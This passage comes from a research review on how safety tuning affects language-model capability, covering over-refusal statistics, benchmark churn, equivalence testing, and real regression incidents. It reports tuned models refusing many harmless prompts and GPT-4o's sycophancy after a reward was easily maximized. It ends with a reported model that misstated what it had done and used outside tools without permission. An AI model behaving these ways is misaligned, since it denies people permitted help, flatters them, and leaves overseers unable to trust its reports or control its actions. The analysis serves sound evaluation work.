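3. Give the teacher the same prompt without that material, and calculate how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer.
4. Adjust the student to reduce the gap between the two.

For each token, the gap is:

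gap = log P_student(token | full prompt) − log P_teacher(token | clean prompt)

If the student replies "Sure" to a harmful request placed inside a story, the teacher, which is given only the bare request, assigns "Sure" a very low probability. Because the gap between their probabilities is large, training pushes the student away from that word. Training changes the student little where the two already agree.

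The older method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), trains the student to imitate answers that the teacher generated once, in advance. Both methods made three models much more resistant to jailbreaks, but their side effects were very different.

| Model and test | Before | After BCT | After on-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA Diamond | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |
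| gpt-oss-20b, IFEval | 74.1% | 10.2% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA Diamond | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, IFEval | 84.1% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GPQA Diamond | 40.9% | 39.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, IFEval | 84.3% | 45.3% | 68.4% |

BCT on only 100 harmful prompts eliminated nearly all of gpt-oss-20b's accuracy. BCT against sycophancy did less damage, lowering the model's scores on the three tests by 15 to 35 points. On-policy training kept the scores within about seven points of where they started and also reduced sycophancy more.

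After on-policy jailbreak training, Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on GPQA Diamond and almost 22 on MATH-500, which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title. In the jailbreak experiments, the researchers also used a learning rate ten times as high for BCT as for the new method, so some of the new method's advantage may come from its lower learning rate.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, made a fairer comparison. They trained five Qwen and DeepSeek models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, adjusting all the weights and using the same learning rate for every method. In their on-policy method, the frozen teacher is given an extra instruction to refuse harmful requests or to be helpful with harmless ones, and the student is trained to behave as if it had been given the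 instruction. The table shows averages across the five models, calculated from the paper's per-model results. The reasoning column covers mathematics, science and programming.

| Training | Reasoning average | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 0.7% |
| SafeChain examples | 63.8% | 1.6% |
| Examples the model wrote in advance | 64.8% | 9.9% |
| On-policy | 67.9% | 7.0% |

With matched settings, on-policy training preserved about three more points than training on self-written examples, a much smaller gap than Han and colleagues found. On-policy training almost eliminated the safety tax on these tests.

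Fu and colleagues attribute the gain to which tokens the training affects. They compared a small Qwen model's next-token probabilities with those of a copy instructed to refuse. The two differed most in the first ten tokens of a response, especially at words like "Sure" and "Here" that begin a compliant answer. Imitation gives every token of a refusal equal weight, so much of the training goes into details unrelated to the decision to refuse. On-policy training mostly changes the few tokens that determine whether the model refuses.

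### How closely this resembles developers' training

Huang and colleagues call their procedure a simplified pipeline: one round of reasoning training, then one round of training on refusals, with nothing to preserve the model's ability to answer ordinary questions. They contrast it with DeepSeek's account of training R1, where the final stage used reinforcement learning to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining reasoning. They caution that their findings may not apply to safety tuning by reinforcement learning.

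Later experiments suggest that reinforcement learning lowers scores less. When Lee and colleagues applied it to their smallest Qwen model, with rewards for safe and correctly formatted answers, the model's reasoning average rose from 45.0% to 45.7%. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded three DeepSeek models only for safe responses, and the models lost between 0.9 and 3.8 points across tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge.

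Sun and colleagues' own method mixes safety problems with ordinary reasoning problems. At each training step, it calculates one adjustment that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning:

new g_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] × g_r

The dot product g_s · g_r is negative when the adjustments conflict. Otherwise, the second term is zero and the safety adjustment is unchanged. With this method, the three models' averages changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points. The correction itself may have contributed little to these results. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH-500 instead of 93.1%, a difference that could easily be noise on 500 problems.

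The same team trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on 15,000 prompts using 1,024 processors. This experiment is the closest to a developer's scale of those described here. The model's MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, which is probably more than chance would explain on such a large test. However, the published comparison for this model includes no mathematics test, and a safety tax would be most likely to appear in mathematics.

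Huang and colleagues' 31-point loss is therefore probably far larger than a careful developer would see. Model size alone does not explain the difference. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, SafeChain lowered the smallest Qwen model's score by 12.7 points and did not lower the score of the 8-billion-parameter model. But the models that Huang and colleagues damaged were four times as large as the 8-billion-parameter one. Gentler training, a mixture of data and reinforcement learning all seem to reduce the loss. A developer would also notice a 31-point loss before release, so this kind of regression is less likely than most to reach users.

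### Lost ability or lost access

Several results suggest that the tuned models had lost access to their reasoning ability and not the ability itself.

Some scores are too low for lost knowledge to explain. After BCT, gpt-oss-20b scored 3.5% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would score about 25%. Xie and colleagues' model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro after training on R1-ACT, where guessing among ten options would score 10%. These models must usually have failed to give an answer the evaluator could mark, whether because they refused, used the wrong format or reached the output limit. Han and colleagues did find that BCT made gpt-oss-20b refuse many more harmless requests.

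Training on only 100 refusals seems unlikely to erase a model's knowledge of algebra, but it could teach the model to stop reasoning. Reinforcement learning can also recover reasoning after bad fine-tuning, as Misra and colleagues showed with a small Olmo model fine-tuned on incorrect sums.

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, s1.1-32B may have lost some real ability. After DirectRefusal tuning, it scored 48.8% on MATH-500, well below the 65.2% of the Qwen model it came from. If the tuning had only switched off the long reasoning, the score should have fallen to about the Qwen model's level. But ordinary assistants also write out steps when they solve a math problem, even without a separate reasoning section, so a model that had learned to skip all working could do worse than the Qwen model without having forgotten anything.

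Researchers could test directly whether the tuned model has lost the ability by starting its reasoning with the first few sentences of the original model's solution and letting it continue. If its accuracy recovered, the model still had the ability but had been failing to use it. This matters to developers because that failure should be easier to repair than a lost ability.

### Which scores fall, and what they still miss

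GPQA is a multiple-choice test, but its scores fell almost as reliably as those on the mathematics tests. The multiple-choice format evidently doesn't prevent a drop when the model reasons in writing before it chooses. Scores on knowledge tests can fall for the same reason. Sun and colleagues had a model judge written answers to MMLU questions, and one rival safety method lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 67.7% to 51.1%.

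Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which does not write a long chain of reasoning before answering, kept almost the same GPQA and MATH-500 scores after the same jailbreak training. The argument that benchmarks miss regressions is thus weakest for tests that depend on long written reasoning, and strongest for knowledge tests in which the model selects a listed option without writing anything, as in log-likelihood scoring. However, Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost 39 points on IFEval after BCT, so a developer who checked only science and mathematics would have missed a severe regression in following instructions.

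Reasoning tests can miss over-refusal just as completely. Lee and colleagues' light training on DirectRefusal tests this fairly directly, because they measured both the models' average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks (AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA) and their refusals of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

| Model | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Harmless refused before | Harmless refused after |
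|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 45.0% | 40.6% | 5.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.9% | 64.0% | 1.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 74.5% | 74.3% | 0.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.1% | 78.0% | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 53.8% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 69.2% | 67.6% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 67.7% | 62.9% | 0.4% | 50.0% |

All seven models refused many more harmless prompts after training, but five models' reasoning averages changed by less than two points. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model refused almost a third of the harmless prompts and still gave harmful responses to a third of the prompts in a standard safety test, but neither problem was apparent from its reasoning scores.

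Methods that reduce the safety tax can still make models refuse more harmless prompts, which knowledge and reasoning benchmarks miss. The 7-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained lost only 0.7 points on its general tests, but what appears to be the same version refused 47.7% of harmless prompts, up from 4.7%. Adding harmless prompts to the training brought that down to 22.3%. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, on-policy training lowered reasoning accuracy by less than half a point but made refusals of harmless prompts ten times as common. With crude tuning, developers can at least see from a drop in a reasoning score that something has gone wrong. As they get better at protecting those scores, they will lose that warning unless they also count refusals.

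## What item-by-item comparison shows

A benchmark score can hold steady while many of the answers behind it change. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before safety tuning. After tuning, it misses 10 of those 70 but gets 10 of the other 30 right, so it still scores 70%. Someone who relied on one of the lost answers is worse off, and the new ones probably don't help them. Researchers can detect these changes only by comparing the two models question by question.

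### Losses, gains and churn

An item-by-item comparison starts from two shares. Forgetting (F) is the share of items that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer (BT) is the share that go from wrong to right. The change in score is the difference between them, and churn is their sum:

change in accuracy = BT − F

churn = BT + F

In the example, F and BT are both 10%, so the score does not change but churn is 20%.

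Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues introduced this kind of count for compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), and called the changed items flips. Compression reduces the computing resources a model needs, often by storing its weights less precisely (quantization). Across six quantization methods and seven tests, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of items flipped. The idea is older than this work, and Felicio cites 2016 research on churn in the predictions of retrained models in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026).

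Losses and gains nearly cancel, which is odd because a right answer on a four-option test can change to any of three wrong options, while a wrong answer has only one correct option to change to. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by how close the options are in probability. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's top option led the next by an average of 0.76 when the model was right but only 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance could more easily change a wrong answer. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

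At those rates, a model with 60% accuracy goes from right to wrong on 3.0% of all items and changes its wrong answer on another 5.3%. If a third of those changed answers were correct, the model would gain 1.8% of items, offsetting a little over half of the loss. Dutta and colleagues say the real share is typically above a third because the remaining options are not equally likely.

This explanation fits compression better than post-training, because compression disturbs a model more or less at random. Post-training pushes a model in a particular direction, so its gains and losses may occur on different kinds of questions.

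### Correcting for lucky guesses

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues applied item-by-item comparison to post-training in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They tested nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after a stage of training, on close to 100 tests and subtests. They argue that an average is a poor measure of knowledge because knowing one fact, such as the name of one US president, does not make up for forgetting another.

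Guessing complicates the count. Two models that answer true-or-false questions at random would show forgetting of 25%, although neither knew anything to forget. Harmon and colleagues correct for this in three steps:

1. Assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. There are then k − 1 wrong guesses for every lucky one, so a model with accuracy a has a lucky share of (1 − a) / (k − 1).
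2. A loss by pure chance needs a lucky guess before training and a wrong answer after it. If the guesses are independent, the expected share of such losses is F_chance = [(1 − a_before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − a_after).
3. Subtract this from the raw count, with zero as the minimum: F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0).

If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%, the share of questions the model answered correctly by luck before training is 0.20 / 3, or 0.0667. Multiplying that by 0.30, the share it gets wrong afterwards, gives 0.02. Subtracting this from raw forgetting leaves a corrected figure of 8%. The paper's text gives "about 6%" for this example, which does not follow from its formula.

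The correction for backward transfer works out to the same product, so it subtracts the same amount from gains and losses. The net change stays the same unless one of them reaches zero.

The correction may remove too much. A fine-tuned model behaves much like the model it was trained from, so the two will often pick the same option even when neither can answer the question. Chance flips would then be rarer than the formula assumes. Harmon and colleagues checked their results against a stricter count that included only items on which repeated runs agreed. The two measures were highly correlated, so the correction probably does not distort the overall pattern.

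### Where post-training gained and lost

The table shows the corrected results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, before and after Meta's instruction tuning.

| Group of tests | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Logic | 10.9% | 17.0% |
| Language | 10.4% | 8.9% |
| Liberal arts | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Mathematics | 7.3% | 19.3% |
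| Common sense | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Science and technology | 5.9% | 15.1% |
| Mathematics with written answers | 1.6% | 11.8% |
| All groups | 10.8% | 11.4% |

Overall, gains exceeded losses by only 0.6 points, but more than one item in five changed. Losses were concentrated in culture and knowledge, and the largest gains were in mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model followed this pattern, losing 16.5% of items in culture and 15.0% in knowledge while gaining 19.0% in mathematics. Reasoning training sharpened the contrast, with QwQ-32B gaining 54.8% of items in mathematics with written answers and losing 15.7% in culture.

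The group names make the losses sound broader than they are. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations. "Knowledge" combines two MMLU subjects with a reading test and an object-counting task. Most MMLU subjects are in the science and technology or liberal arts groups, where Llama gained more than it lost. The results therefore don't show that instruction tuning erased much of the knowledge that MMLU tests.

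The prompts also differed. Pretrained models received a few worked examples, while post-trained models received an instruction to think step by step. On MMLU, the pretrained models answered without written reasoning. Some of the gains in mathematics must come from the difference in prompts, and Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to better access to what the models already knew. They say that when an item goes from right to wrong, the model may likewise have lost access to the knowledge rather than the knowledge itself.

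Comparisons that start from an assistant avoid most of this problem, because both models get the same kind of prompt. The 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model is a smaller relative of the one in Huang and colleagues' experiment. In liberal arts, reasoning training changed its answers from right to wrong on 7.4% of items and from wrong to right on 6.3%. Accuracy fell by about one point, although nearly one item in seven changed.

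The study shows that a total score can stay stable after ordinary post-training even when results on individual items change substantially. It cannot show which facts safety tuning puts at risk, because none of these models went through safety tuning in isolation.

### Telling real changes from noise

Some items flip even when nobody has changed the model. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command, and 1.3% of items flipped. Changing the serving software, the number of chips or the type of chip flipped between 2.4% and 2.8%. In theory none of this should affect the answers, but rounding errors accumulate and occasionally change which word the model picks.

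Kübler and colleagues object to using flips as a measure of damage. Two of their compressed Llama models had almost the same churn (8.7% and 9.0%), but the first scored slightly higher than the original and the second scored 0.79 points lower. The researchers recommend testing whether losses outnumber gains.

Dutta and colleagues studied compressed models. A compressed model is supposed to replace the original without anyone noticing, so any change in its answers counts against it. They found that compressed models with more flips did worse in two-turn conversations judged by GPT-4. Safety tuning has a similar goal for requests it doesn't target. A model that learns to refuse requests for bomb recipes should answer accounting questions as it did before. Churn is therefore relevant even when gains match losses, provided researchers first measure how much of it is noise.

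*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared successive versions of small Llama and Qwen models on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, asking each model every question ten times. Cacioli counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate rose or fell by more than 1.96 standard errors of the difference. Between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, with 15.3% of questions reliably improving and 12.7% reliably getting worse. More law questions got worse than improved, while the reverse was true in physics, psychology and economics.

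New versions usually involve new pretraining too, so these changes are not all due to post-training. The method still shows how much a single run misses. For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared one answer per question from each model, generated without random sampling. That comparison missed 42% of the reliably changed items, and a quarter of the flips it found were not reliable changes.

Scoring can create flips too. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) rescored the same outputs from a small Qwen model using a different rule for extracting answers, and the model's GSM8K accuracy went from 23.2% to 56.6%. This is one model on one test, but the effect was larger than any Singh measured from compression.

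Extraction errors also affected results in Harmon and colleagues' study. Some of the code-trained models put the answer inside a Python program or gave a number where the test required a letter. An extraction rule that worked before training would count those items as forgotten. When the researchers extracted the answers with another language model, the most extreme results became milder but the overall trends stayed the same.

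### Equal scores, different answers

Singh also measured how often gains and losses cancel in published results, using 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The models range from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each comparison covers one test or part of a test, such as an MMLU subject.

The median churn was 12.0% and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, so churn was about five times the net change. Calculating the ratio for each comparison and taking the median gives a lower figure of 3.85, excluding comparisons with no net change.

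In 145 of the comparisons, the two models had exactly the same score, but in 128 of those they got different items right. The most extreme case was an MMLU subject with 198 questions, on which the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others, so a third of the results changed. Equal scores occur by chance more easily on short tests like this one, so the typical case is a better guide. Half of the 145 pairs differed on more than 7% of items.

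Gains and losses cancelled out even more completely between two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B. On 1,000 GSM8K problems, they scored within 0.6 points of each other but differed on 17.7% of the items. Across eight such comparisons, the median churn was 12.7 times the net difference. A researcher comparing two safety methods applied to the same model may face a similar problem, since the resulting models would also be closely related.

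### Why finding no difference is not enough

Researchers can test whether a drop in score is larger than chance would produce. The standard test for paired results, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the items that flipped. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version:

1. Count the items that went from right to wrong (b) and from wrong to right (c).
2. Assume that the two models are equally accurate. Each flipped item is then as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin.
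3. Calculate the probability of getting at least b losses in b + c tosses. A very low probability is evidence that the model got worse.

The compressed Llama model that lost 0.79 points was evaluated on 25,282 items. The published rates imply about 1,240 losses and 1,040 gains, and the probability of so many losses by chance was about 0.00002. Pairing the items gave a standard error of 0.19 points for the difference, compared with about 0.44 if the two scores were treated as independent. With the paired test, Kübler and colleagues could detect a drop of only 0.3 points in a larger Llama model.

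On a short test, the same method can easily miss a real loss. Suppose safety tuning changes the results on 70 of 500 items, with 40 losses and 30 gains. The score falls by 2 points, but if losses and gains were equally likely, at least 40 of the 70 changes would be losses about 14% of the time, so the drop is not statistically significant. The 90% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 0.8, so a researcher could truthfully report no significant drop even though the data are compatible with a serious one.

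### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the true difference between the models is at least as large as some margin m, and the data have to rule this out. The researcher chooses m in advance as the largest difference they are prepared to ignore. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one for a loss of m and one for a gain of m. The models count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −m and +m. The 500-item example would fail at a margin of 2 points, because a loss of 4.8 points is still possible.

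About 71% of the comparisons in Singh's data were inconclusive. They showed no significant difference under McNemar's test but also failed an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, so the published results can't establish either damage or equivalence for those models.

Singh calculates how many items an equivalence test needs from the churn between the two models:

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × √churn / m]²

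The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate for each one-sided test. The 0.842 is meant to give an 80% chance of passing (the test's power) when the two models are equally accurate. For MMLU, the median churn in Singh's data is 14%. With a margin of 2 points, the formula gives [(2.487 × 0.374) / 0.02]², or 2,164 items. With a margin of 1 point it gives 8,656, because halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed.

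These numbers are somewhat too low for the stated power. Each one-sided test has an 80% chance of succeeding, but the model passes only if both succeed. When the true difference is zero, the two tests never both fail at these sample sizes, so their 20% chances of failure add up to 40% and the model passes only 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which increases the requirements for MMLU to about 3,000 and 12,000 items.

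The next table applies both versions to five tests at a margin of 2 points.

| Test | Median churn under compression | Items needed by Singh's formula | Items needed for 80% power | Items available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | About 3,000 | 14,042 |
| MATH | 14.1% | About 2,180 | About 3,020 | 500 in MATH-500 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.3% | 827 | About 1,150 | 12,032 |
| IFEval | 5.2% | 800 | About 1,110 | 541 |
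| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | About 1,040 | 448 |

At these rates of churn, the full MMLU and MMLU-Pro tests are easily large enough to test for a 2-point loss, but MATH-500, IFEval and GPQA are too small. A steady score on any of those three does not rule out a loss of 2 points or more. Difficulty does not determine how many items a test needs. GPQA is much harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many items, because compression changed a smaller share of its results.

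All these churn rates come from compressed models, and safety tuning may produce quite different ones. Singh warns against applying them to other kinds of comparison. The MMLU-Pro figure comes from only five comparisons. The Llama model in Harmon and colleagues' study had a churn of 22% after instruction tuning, even with the correction for guessing. At that rate, a test with a margin of 1 point and 80% power would need about 19,000 items, more than MMLU contains. Researchers planning a test for a safety method should first measure churn on their own pair of models.

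### Which claims of equivalence readers can check

Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, or nearly so. They came from research papers, model cards and software vendors' documentation. None of the sources had declared a numerical margin in advance. None had released item-by-item results for the tests behind the claim, although three had done so for other tests. Five reported too little to check the claim numerically.

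Of the 11 claims that Singh could check, 10 rested on enough items for an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, by the formula above, and the last was borderline. But nobody had set a margin for such a test. The audit is small and does not show that any of the claims were false.

If a report omits the margin, readers can choose one and apply it to the report's data, but they need item-by-item results to calculate churn or run either paired test, because two average scores are not enough. Singh points out that the results for a few thousand items would take up only a few megabytes.

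### What a passed test still allows

Even a well-designed equivalence test limits only the net change in accuracy. If churn on MMLU is 14% and gains equal losses, a model can pass even though 7% of the items went from right to wrong and another 7% from wrong to right. On the full test, that is about 980 questions that the model used to answer correctly and now gets wrong. These losses could all fall in a few subjects. Reporting churn beside the net change would show how many items changed, and a breakdown by subject would show which subjects they were in.

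An equivalence test on log-likelihood scores cannot detect a refusal or a change of tone, however many items it uses. For example, a model that now opens every reply with flattery could have zero churn on MMLU.

Some changes in behavior don't produce flips. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) examines models that go through several rounds of preference training, each for a different goal. The paper notes that later rounds may weaken a model's preference for the better of two replies without reversing it. To find such losses, the researchers track which reply the model favors in each pair and how strongly it favors that reply.

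Researchers can, however, run equivalence tests on behavior directly. Gringras used them on four sets of safety tests to compare plain prompts with three kinds of software that guide a model through a task in several steps. Of the 12 comparisons, 4 showed equivalence within 2 points. One kind of software was equivalent to plain prompts on sycophancy, and another was equivalent on refusals of harmless prompts. Safety researchers could use the same test to compare a model before and after tuning.

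Ruling out a small rise in refusals would take more prompts than the usual tests contain. If tuning changed the outcome on 5% of XSTest's 250 prompts, a test with 80% power could only rule out a rise of more than about 4 percentage points. A smaller rise could still be noticeable in a model that had refused almost nothing before.

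## Regressions that reached users

The warmth experiment showed that training can make a model less accurate while most of its benchmark scores hold, but the researchers changed the model's manner on purpose. Evidence that products get worse by accident comes from a few incidents that developers or outsiders have written up. These reports can show that something went wrong, and sometimes why, but they are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because somebody has to notice it and decide to publish.

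### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

In the summer of 2023, people argued over whether GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of the model on the same prompts. Several of the results look like a severe loss of ability.

| Task for GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (told to reason step by step) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
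| The same, without that instruction | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Counting "happy numbers" (told to reason step by step) | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| The same, without that instruction | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Code that passes its tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removing any other text | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

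The drop in the code score came from formatting. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version wrapped its code in Markdown code fences (triple backticks), which aren't valid Python, so the code failed to run. Once the researchers removed the fences, the June version solved 35 of the 50 problems, compared with 26 for the March version. With so few problems, the improvement could be luck, but the results give no sign that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

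The arithmetic results, which come from problems about happy numbers, are a little harder to interpret. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 becomes 1 + 9 = 10, which becomes 1. When told to work through such a problem, the March version wrote an average of about 2,160 characters, while the June version did not follow the instruction and wrote about 10 characters. Without the instruction, the June version did slightly better than the March one. This suggests that GPT-4 had stopped showing its working but could still do the arithmetic, although nobody confirmed this by getting the June version to write out the steps.

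The June version answered "composite" for about 99% of the 1,000 numbers in the prime-number test. Half of the numbers were composite, so it scored about 51%. With the same pattern of answers, it would have scored about 2% on a test of only primes and nearly 100% on a test of only composites. None of these scores would be much evidence of how well it understood prime numbers.

A change of format can still be a regression. Software that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have failed in June, though a person reading the code in a chat window might have preferred the new layout. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to answer questions about 200 abstracts with a yes or no in square brackets. It complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalized the first letter. Few people would mind the capital letter, but a program that expected lowercase would have rejected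 almost every answer.

The last two rows of the table come closest to what worries critics of knowledge benchmarks, a large change in behavior that barely affects the score. GPT-4 went from answering nearly all survey questions to declining more than three quarters of them, often saying that an AI has no personal opinions, while its score on the medical exam fell by only about four points. Whether the refusals made it worse is debatable, since some users prefer a chatbot that stays out of politics. But a developer who looked only at the medical score would have seen little sign of so large a change. The researchers were outsiders and couldn't see what OpenAI had altered between the two versions, so they couldn't trace the changes to a particular kind of training.

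### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a much fuller account of a later regression, in which an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. These included better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reinforcement learning reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made this worse because people sometimes favor agreeable answers. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, similarly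 suspects that the new reward was too easy to maximize. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part" and published no experiment that separates their effects.

Before the launch, the update went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
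| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model comes across in use | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI did test the update's behavior, and says that its offline evaluations, "especially those testing behavior", generally looked good. But the checks required before release didn't include a test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gives no MMLU score for the update and names no other benchmark, so the incident can't show how the update affected MMLU scores. It is good evidence that a set of tests can miss a regression it doesn't cover.

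The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because it counted the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the update had used to train the model. A model trained to please people in the moment should do well on that measure even if its advice is bad. OpenAI later concluded that these tests lacked the signals needed to show sycophancy in enough detail.

The testers had the best information, but their concerns were about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, calls this the biggest miss of the episode. That seems right in hindsight, but the decision was harder at the time because, as Lambert points out, models that feel odd are common in development and it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them. OpenAI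 published no record of how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight the testers' unease deserved.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI spent the weekend watching user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early trial for users who volunteer to give feedback. It also committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. Until then, it had mostly used its hallucination and deception tests to track progress over time, and the results had not directly blocked launches.

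### Claude Code in spring 2026

From early March 2026, users complained that Claude had got worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes that didn't involve training, made to its programming assistant Claude Code and two related products.

Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordier than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless a task needed more. Anthropic found no regression in several weeks of internal testing and released the change on April 16. It then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop from the length limit for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

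The added line changed only the prompt and left the model's weights the same, so the model cannot have lost any knowledge. The incident is relevant to post-training only by analogy. Anthropic also uses training to make its models less wordy, and says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so training a model to be brief could plausibly do the same kind of damage. Nobody has used this incident to test that.

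The 3% drop is also hard to interpret because Anthropic does not name the evaluation, give its size, or say whether the drop is in percentage points. Testing many lines of a prompt on many evaluations will produce a few drops by chance. A similar drop in two models makes chance less likely, but ruling it out would require the item-by-item results. Removing the line was still sensible, since the main downside was some extra text.

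The length limit cannot explain most of the complaints, because it was live for only four days and they had started more than a month earlier. The other two changes had been around for longer:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before acting, to stop long delays. Its own tests had shown slightly lower performance, and it judged the extra speed worth the loss. Users disagreed, and it reversed the decision on April 7.
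- On March 26, it introduced a bug that affected any session left idle for more than an hour. From then on, Claude lost its earlier reasoning at every turn, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and it took until April 10 to fix.

In the first case, the tests worked but the company misjudged what users wanted. The bug is more like MMLU's blind spots, since an evaluation that runs each task straight through never leaves a session idle for an hour. Anthropic says that neither its evaluations nor its internal use reproduced the users' problems at first, and that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

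Anthropic found the effect of the length limit while investigating these broader complaints. The limit might well have stayed in place much longer if the other two changes had not annoyed people. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release changes that could make the model less capable.

### The model OpenAI did not release

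Developers can also catch a regression in behavior before users see it. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in The Wall Street Journal on September 28, reported that OpenAI had canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it had regressed from GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it would proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

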